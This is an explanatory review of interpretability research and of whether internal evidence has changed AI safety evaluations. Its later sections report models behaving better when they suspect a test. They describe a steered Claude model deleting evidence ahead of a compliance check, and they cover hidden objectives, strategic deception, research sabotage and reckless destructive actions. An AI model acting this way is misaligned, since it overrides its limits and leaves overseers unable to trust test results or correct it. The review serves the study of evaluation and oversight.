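If several parts of a network can each produce the right answer, several explanations may pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many did. They call an explanation "identifiable", a term from statistics, if it is the only one that meets researchers' criteria.

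Researchers trained a very small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler steps. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check for "first but not second" and for "second but not first". Explaining the network means identifying which steps it takes and which neurons carry them out.

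The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to try every circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, they could interpret the neurons in each circuit as a consistent set of logical steps in about 536 ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where interventions had exactly the effects each algorithm predicts. They found such places for both algorithms, 159 in total.

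These numbers overstate the problem, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. But many of the explanations contradict one another, and choosing the simplest still left more than one. Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the typical number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000.

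*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, from the same French research unit, explains the difficulty with an even smaller network. The network's input is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. One researcher removes B, sees that the network still works and concludes that A is the mechanism, while another removes A and concludes that it is B. Each circuit reproduces the network's output exactly, and the two are equally simple.

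One more intervention resolves the ambiguity. If the researchers force A to be 1 while the input is 0, the whole network outputs 1, but a circuit that contains only B would output 0. Only the explanation with both components fits this result. So the ambiguity comes partly from testing too few interventions, just as a fixed set of exam questions can't distinguish a general method from memorised answers. But in a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the rival explanations.

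It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Networks trained on several functions at once had fewer possible explanations, at least up to four functions, and a language model does many things with the same weights, so it may have fewer too. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that language models may be different, but think anyone who claims this should explain why the problem would disappear.

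Some researchers doubt that an explanation has to be unique. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, named after Lagrange and Hamilton, that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Wu and colleagues made a similar argument in their 2024 reply to Makelov's warning, where they argued that the explanations their method produces are useful as long as they let people predict and control the model.

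That defence is fair for someone who only wants to steer a model. But an evaluator usually wants to know what the model will do in situations she hasn't tried, and rival circuits that give the same answers to her test questions may give different answers there. Physicists don't have this worry about Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, because the two formulations give the same answers everywhere.

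### Splitting activations into features

A researcher who uses a probe has to decide beforehand what to look for. Sparse autoencoders were meant to remove that limitation by finding a model's concepts without a researcher having to name them first. Researchers used one to find the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the transcoders used in circuit tracing are closely related.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes a list of activations *x*, turns it into a much longer list of features *f*, and tries to rebuild *x* from them:

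*f* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*)

rebuilt *x* = *Df* + *c*

Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* to minimise

(difference between *x* and rebuilt *x*)² + λ × (sum of the features)

The second term penalises active features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, so the autoencoder learns to describe each activation with a few features out of many thousands. Researchers hope that these features match the concepts the model uses, since a short description of a sentence about San Francisco might include the Golden Gate Bridge.

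This formula doesn't require the features to match the model's true concepts. Nobody has a list of those concepts to check the features against, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial data from features they had chosen themselves. The autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of these features, which is a poor result, although artificial data may be harder or easier than real activations. Heap and colleagues had already shown in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights also find features that look meaningful.

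Mueller and colleagues' benchmark tests the features by intervention. In one task, models answer multiple-choice science questions. The hypothesis is that a model first works out the position of the right option, say third in the list, and then looks up the letter beside it. The researchers tried to find each of these two steps in the activations, and scored each method by how often an intervention had the predicted effect. These are the results for Gemma 2, averaged over its layers:

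| What the researchers intervened on | Position of the answer | Letter of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Directions learned for this purpose | 76% | 88% |
| A selection of the original activations | 63% | 82% |
| A selection of autoencoder features | 54% | 70% |
| All the activations at that point | 43% | 63% |

The method in the top row had an advantage because it learned its directions from examples of the step it was meant to find. The fair comparison is between the two middle rows, where the researchers used the same selection method. There, the autoencoder's features did worse than the single numbers they were meant to improve on. On the benchmark's other tasks, the features did about as well as those numbers, or worse.

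In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders, reported disappointing results with them. They wanted to detect harmful requests from users. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some of which used tricks to get round a model's safeguards, and tested the probes on new prompts with different tricks. They also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capitals.

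An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new tricks. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 features could, and it did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse when the tricks changed. The team had expected the opposite, because a probe that uses a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than one that uses thousands of raw numbers. A linear probe given the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost information the probe needed.

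Smith and colleagues made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after this and several similar results elsewhere. They doubt that related tools, including transcoders, will transform the field soon. They still see some use for sparse autoencoders, whose features had helped them notice that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in a bracket, which a probe could have exploited. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods could reveal this kind of problem in a dataset about as well, though they leave open whether autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

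These negative results don't overturn the finding about Dallas, because the change to "Sacramento" is evidence about the Texas and California features even if one doubts the method that found them. They are a reason not to trust a feature's label until somebody has tested that feature with a similar experiment.

### Models with a known circuit

Researchers can check a method properly if they build the mechanism themselves. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to use a circuit they had specified to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". They then scored methods for finding circuits by how often each ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside it. Guessing would score about 0.5, and the best method scored 0.81.

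Patching each connection in turn should be the most direct method, but it scored only 0.28. The researchers used fewer examples for it because it is slow, and it can miss the combined effect of several connections because it tests them one at a time.

Some of the faster methods are good at finding circuits that behave like the full model. Using a shared benchmark, Mueller and colleagues measured the gap in behaviour between the two over a range of circuit sizes, where 0 means no gap. On ordinary models, random circuits scored around 0.7, while the best method overall scored between 0.00 and 0.22. But the same method scored 0.71 on the model with the known circuit, where a perfect score is 1. Finding a circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour is easier than finding the one the model uses, as Méloux and colleagues' results would lead us to expect.

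### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) took an ambitious and different approach from autoencoders in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for the concepts that Anthropic's Claude models could put into words, whether or not they do.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model says, now or later. They calculate this for a thousand prompts and average the results:

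*J* = average of (change in final activations / change in activations at this layer)

Multiplying a model's activations by *J* gives a rough prediction of its final activations, which the model's last step converts into a score for every token. Ranking the tokens by score gives a list of words that the activations tend to make the model say. The averaging captures an activation's general effect instead of its effect in one prompt.

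When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it just counted to five. Meanwhile, the lens listed words such as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The lens avoids some of the problems with other methods. Researchers don't train it on labelled examples, so it can't learn a task as Hewitt and Liang's probes did. They also intervened on the model to test whether it uses the representations the lens finds. When they suppressed these representations, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it had trouble with more complex internal reasoning.

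If a model thinks with the same representations it would use to speak, then training that changes what it would say should also change how it behaves. In their boldest test, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. Suppressing the new representations largely removed the improvement. A false theory would probably have failed this test, so the result is better evidence than striking word lists.

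A 20-token prompt in a 50-layer model produces 1,000 word lists, and anyone who reads them all will find some remarkable words by chance, much as the scanner appeared to find emotions in the salmon. It helps to choose which words to look for before reading the lists. Gurnee and colleagues consider the lens's picture approximate and incomplete. They acknowledge that it covers only concepts that fit in a single token, that its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers, and that an activation can be broken down into words in more than one way.

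The "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory of how the brain makes information available for speech and deliberate thought. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop that theory, responded at Anthropic's invitation in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Commentators can assess the comparison with the brain, but checking the measurements requires other models with public weights. That checking has begun on a small scale with *J-Space*, an explainer on the website Hugging Face that reproduces a simple example on an open model.

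### Presence, use and a full account

Current methods can now establish that a model's activations contain a piece of information. This requires new examples and a control task suited to the likely shortcuts. Crediting the model with having worked the information out also requires a comparison with random networks. Barez and colleagues urge caution about what follows from the information's presence, but its presence is enough for some purposes, such as an alarm for harmful requests.

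Researchers can also show that a model uses a representation, but only for the prompts and interventions they have tried. The evidence is strongest when they predicted a specific change in the answer, as with "Sacramento", and patched in values that the model itself produces. Such evidence supports the claim that the representation contributes to the answer, but not that the model depends on it.

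Nobody can yet fully explain how a large model does something as broad as diagnosing an illness. The closest anyone has come is still the explanation of how a tiny network does clock addition. Barez and colleagues say that the field's standards are still developing and that it is unclear whether its current methods are suitable for the most serious safety problems. If a company announces that it has found the circuit for deception, the safest interpretation is that it has found parts of the model that affect deceptive answers to the prompts it tested.

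## Whether internal evidence has changed the verdict of an evaluation

Some developers now examine a model's activations as well as its behaviour before releasing it. Barez and colleagues observe that many researchers assume understanding a model's internals makes AI systems safer, and call this assumption largely untested. One way to test it is to look for cases where an internal finding led evaluators to a different judgement from the one they would have reached on behaviour alone. The best-documented attempts concern evaluation awareness, a weakness of behavioural tests that internal methods seem well suited to correct.

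### Why it matters if a model recognises a test

In one test for political flattery, a simulated user kept stating a strong opinion to Claude Sonnet 4.5, listening to its reservations and at once adopting the opposite view. The third time, the model said, "I think you're testing me". The exchange appears in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes its evaluations of a new model.)

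The model was right. But if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the test makes it look safer than it is. Suppose it suspects a test in a share *q* of the runs and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in a share *m* of the others. The evaluator then sees

observed rate of misbehaviour = (1 − *q*) × *m*

Suppose *q* is 0.8 and *m* is 5 per cent. She would then see a rate of 1 per cent. In ordinary use, where the model has little reason to suspect a test, the rate could be close to 5 per cent. She could discard the runs in which the model mentions a test, but Anthropic points out that this works only if the model always mentions its suspicions.

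An evaluation can also make a model look worse than it is. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave badly because it has realised that the scene is a simulation and nobody will be harmed.

### How often models notice

Three groups counted how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic, using an automated auditor (a model that sets up scenes and plays the user), found such remarks or related refusals in about 13 per cent of the transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found them in 16.6 per cent of its scenarios, compared with 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, found unambiguous references to being tested in 58 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for Opus 4.1.

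The three figures differ so much because the tests do. Many of the scenarios were implausible enough that a human reader would also have suspected a test. Sonnet 4.5 was more likely than its predecessors to mention tests, but not obviously better at spotting them. When the UK institute asked it directly to distinguish tests from real use, it did about as well as earlier models.

Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked each model a few questions about every transcript, such as whether someone was going to use the output or score it. Given one transcript of each kind, the models rated the evaluation as more test-like between 76 and 89 per cent of the time (guessing would give 50). Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and in each of the three companies' model families, the newest model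 did better than the older ones.

Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so by itself. They also found a flaw in how researchers usually measure test recognition. The ratings should not have depended on which model wrote the replies in the real-use transcripts, but this accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation.

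Researchers with access to a model's weights can check whether its activations distinguish evaluation from deployment. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found this distinction in a single model with 70 billion parameters. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) then examined 15 models, from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and found that this signal grew steadily with model size.

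A model's activations may show that a prompt is a test even when its reply doesn't mention one. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish tests from other prompts using activations from at least some layers of all six open models they studied. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies contained no sign of this distinction, and the strength of the internal signal on a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test (the correlation was always below 0.19).

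That correlation could not have been high, because the remarks were so rare. The model that made them most often did so in 6.1 per cent of its replies. Even if it had made them on exactly the prompts with the strongest signal, the correlation would have been only about 0.41. A comparison with random directions in the activations is more informative. For four of the six models, the real signal correlated with the remarks no better than a random one did. An evaluator who counts remarks is therefore probably missing a good deal.

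### Making a model stop suspecting

Anthropic's researchers tried to find out how Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it did not suspect it was being tested. They believed this was the first audit of a leading language model's internals before release.

They began by comparing an early version of the model with the final one. On tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning harmful actions that its developers did not intend, several features connected with fakery and fiction were much more active in the final version. One of these features responded to false statements and invented terms, and it made the model more likely to produce words such as "fake" and "suspicious".

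Next they intervened. They took, for example, the model's activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those at the end of "The following is a real scenario". The difference is a direction *v* that roughly stands for "fictional". While the model worked through a test, they pushed its activations the opposite way at every token:

new *h* = old *h* − *αv*

If *α* is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense. The researchers tried 14 directions, ten from features and four from pairs of prompts like this one.

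In one scene the model played an assistant that had improperly shared its company's techniques with students. A compliance check was coming, but the assistant could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Normally the model emphatically refused to do so. With one of the directions suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. The model had not mentioned a test in the normal run, so an unspoken suspicion that it was being tested may have contributed to its refusal.

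These are the results for three sets of scenes:

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed | Misaligned actions, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptations to misbehave (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | at most 8–9% | about 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | at most a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

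The researchers also suppressed ten random features at the same strength on the first set, and saw no misaligned actions. So a large disturbance doesn't by itself make the model misbehave. But they could not rule out that a direction for "fictional" also represents something about ethics, or that the intervention had made the model reason less well.

The figure of 8–9 per cent is nearer to a worst case than to an estimate of what the model does in real use. It is the highest of 14 results, and the researchers chose the intervention's strength to produce the largest effect they could without making the model incoherent. The comparison with Sonnet 4 is also imprecise, because a difference between 9 and 11 on 100 prompts could easily be chance. But nobody had suppressed Sonnet 4's awareness of being tested. If its good behaviour also depended partly on suspicion, as Anthropic expects of its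 other models, a like-for-like comparison would favour Sonnet 4.5 more strongly.

Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explains some but not all of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models, and it still judged the model generally highly safe. Its reasons were mostly behavioural: staff and outside users had tried early versions without seeing behaviour markedly different from that in the tests, and many less obvious tests had not made the model suspicious. The internal experiment therefore changed how far the test results could be trusted, but not the verdict. If misaligned actions had jumped to 40 per cent, Anthropic would have had great difficulty defending that verdict, so the modest rise is real evidence in the model's favour.

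An instruction can reduce a model's suspicion that it is being tested more effectively than intervening on its activations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines a model that produces a marker in situations that look like tests. Adding a line to its instructions saying that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero, and no intervention on the activations reduced it as much. An evaluator without access to the weights can also add such a line, though it might not work on a more worldly model.

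### The system cards that followed

Evaluators needed no internal evidence in the clearest case of evaluation awareness changing what they were willing to conclude. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic declined to publish full results for a set of scenes about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic didn't trust the model's behaviour in those scenes to be representative because the model had so often said they were tests. Heidari and colleagues mention a later case in which, for the same reason, an outside evaluator refused to give any assessment of a leading model's alignment.

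Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the result as "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly going along with harmful instructions and misuse, with limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic inferred that the model might assist with harmful misuse more often in reality than in tests. It also offered an innocent explanation, that the model may recognise suspicious requests by wondering whether they are tests, in which case it would do the same with real ones. thezvi thinks it should not be hard to find out which explanation is right.

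Li and colleagues list the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 among works showing that such interventions change safety-relevant behaviour. According to commentary on the card, suppression increased deception more sharply than in any earlier model, and Anthropic called this moderately concerning but released the model. If this is accurate, it is the closest an internal result has come to overturning a favourable verdict.

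Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. It still rated the model better than its predecessor on most measures of alignment. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model showed no new concerning alignment properties.

According to the card for Claude Mythos 5, the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted. Anthropic says its interpretability analyses indicate that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. A model that breaks rules knowingly needs a different remedy from one that breaks them by mistake, and a record of its actions may not show which it did. But the recklessness itself was visible in the model's behaviour, and Anthropic's overall comparison of Mythos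 5 with its other models rests on behavioural tests.

Models' behaviour has clearly influenced Anthropic's judgement since then. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes one assessment to increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

Anthropic writes the system cards for its own models, and at least one reader thinks it has been too confident. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the card underestimates evaluation awareness. It also objects that most of the models grading the answers came from the same family as Opus 4.8, so they may agree because they share blind spots. The post doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

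Counting only changed verdicts may understate what the internal work achieved. Anthropic treated the awareness of being tested that it found in Sonnet 4.5 as an urgent sign that its tests had to become more realistic, and better tests are worth having even if the verdict on Sonnet 4.5 stands.

### The model with a hidden objective

Internal methods should help most with hidden objectives, because a model might never mention such an objective, whereas models do sometimes mention tests. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams to look for it without telling them what it was.

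*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats this audit as the main success for internal methods. It reports that teams with interpretability tools did materially better than the team without access to the data.

We can't tell from this audit how much the tools contributed, because the team that did worse lacked the training data as well as the tools. Someone who can search the training data may find the objective there without looking at any activations. To separate the two advantages, the organisers would need teams with both, teams with neither, and teams with only one. If teams with only the data did as well as teams with both, the tools would have added nothing.

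The teams with tools also worked under conditions few auditors have. Seth and Sankarapu call their access to weights, activations and special datasets unusually favourable.

Seth and Sankarapu cite two follow-ups from 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours for comparing auditing techniques. Treutlein and colleagues showed that an audit before deployment can catch an overt saboteur. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that narrow internal evidence is feasible when a developer cooperates. But an overt saboteur is presumably also the kind that behavioural tests are most likely to catch.

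Other results are mixed. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes to tell honest answers from strategically deceptive ones. The probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the honest ones. In the same year, DeLeeuw and colleagues found that automatically labelled sparse-autoencoder features were poor at detecting deception.

Even the good probes would not be enough for a verdict on a mostly honest model. If 100 out of a million answers were deceptive, the probes would catch at least 95 and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. The probes could still be very useful for choosing which answers a person should read.

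### Can behaviour show that something is absent?

Seth and Sankarapu's position is about law more than research. They argue that governments increasingly expect evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and won't escape control, and that behavioural tests can't supply it. A model that hides an objective throughout a test produces the same test record as a model that never had one.

They accept behavioural evidence as sufficient for other claims, such as that a model has a certain capability or that its bias stays within some limit. They call a safety claim "fragile", though it may still be true, if no independent party can check it under comparable conditions or if it goes further beyond the test results than the evidence supports.

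The argument is sound if the model hides perfectly. Most things that hide slip up occasionally, and then testing does count. If a model with a hidden objective gave itself away in 1 per cent of tests, independently each time, the chance that it would get through 500 tests without doing so is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

A clean record would then be strong evidence that it had no such objective. But nobody knows the true rate of slips, and it may be lower in tests than elsewhere if the model can tell it is being evaluated. Internal evidence has to meet the same standard, since a probe that finds nothing tells us little unless it would have detected a real objective.

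Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks to show how widespread the problem is. For each, they compared the access needed to produce the evidence it calls for with the access independent evaluators can get. They rated only Singapore's scheme as partly satisfactory, because most of what it asks for can be tested from outside. California's SB-53 got one of the worst ratings. It asks developers to report on catastrophic risks but leaves out the third-party check that a vetoed predecessor would have required.

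They concede that the ratings involve a good deal of judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 against the legal texts. They code the evidence that SB-53 accepts as behavioural tests and documents, and they rate the law badly because they think its claims need more than that. A regulator might answer that the law requires developers to disclose how they assess risk but doesn't require proof.

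As a remedy, they propose a voluntary trial in which evaluators would receive three kinds of internal evidence for a specific claim: a probe, a patching experiment and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. Independent bodies would set minimum standards in advance, and evaluators would publish the outcome even if they failed to reproduce the developer's results.

Seth and Sankarapu consider the most serious objection to be that internal evidence, which has its own weaknesses, might replace one fragile assurance with another that looks more scientific. Barez and colleagues also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks. Seth and Sankarapu reply that no single line of evidence would be decisive and that three are less likely to agree by accident. If the trial failed, they say, governments should ask developers to prove less.

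The second half of that reply is better than the first. All three lines of evidence could agree and still be wrong in the same way. For example, the probe might have picked out the model's recognition of alarming words, and the patching and the comparison might then have used the same direction. A developer could also train its model to produce neat internal evidence, a risk they acknowledge.

The proposed trial would cover only claims that an evaluator can decide on a set of test cases, such as whether a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. Behavioural tests can already check most of these claims. The trial would therefore be a sensible way to find out how good the internal methods are, because evaluators could compare their results with those of behavioural tests, but a regulator could not use it to learn whether a model has a hidden objective.

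### What outside evaluators can examine

Seth and Sankarapu also list what four leading evaluators usually get from developers under voluntary agreements:

| Evaluator | Main work | Usual access |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests of capabilities and of agents, attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour | Behaviour, with some further access for a subset of models |
| METR | Long software tasks | Behaviour, under a non-disclosure agreement |
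| Apollo Research | Tests for scheming and deception | Behaviour and additional documents |
| FAR.AI | Attacks on the safeguards around models | Behaviour and some targeted further access |

The further access can include activations, but none of the four routinely publishes internal evidence that others could reproduce. Seth and Sankarapu are describing the agreements here, not criticising the evaluators. Running the experiments securely is also a technical problem. They think evaluators could already use probes and small patching experiments on models of 7 to 70 billion weights, inside sealed computing environments that keep the developer's weights secret. Full patching is not yet practical in this way for models of more than about 400 billion weights.

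Outsiders therefore study the internals of open models. The largest model Heidari and colleagues studied had 49 billion weights. Li and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK institute, designed their measure of evaluation awareness to require only the ability to send text to a model. They consider its best complement to be methods that examine a model's internals, but note that these are "not possible on closed-source frontier models".

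Apollo found no strategic deception when it tested an early version of Sonnet 4.5, while comparable models had rates of up to 12 per cent. It also found that the model was sometimes more likely to be honest when its written reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and said it couldn't rule out that this suspicion explained part of the good result. Suppressing the suspicion and rerunning the tests would have addressed that doubt, but this required access to the model's internals, which only Anthropic had. Anthropic suppressed the suspicion in its own tests.
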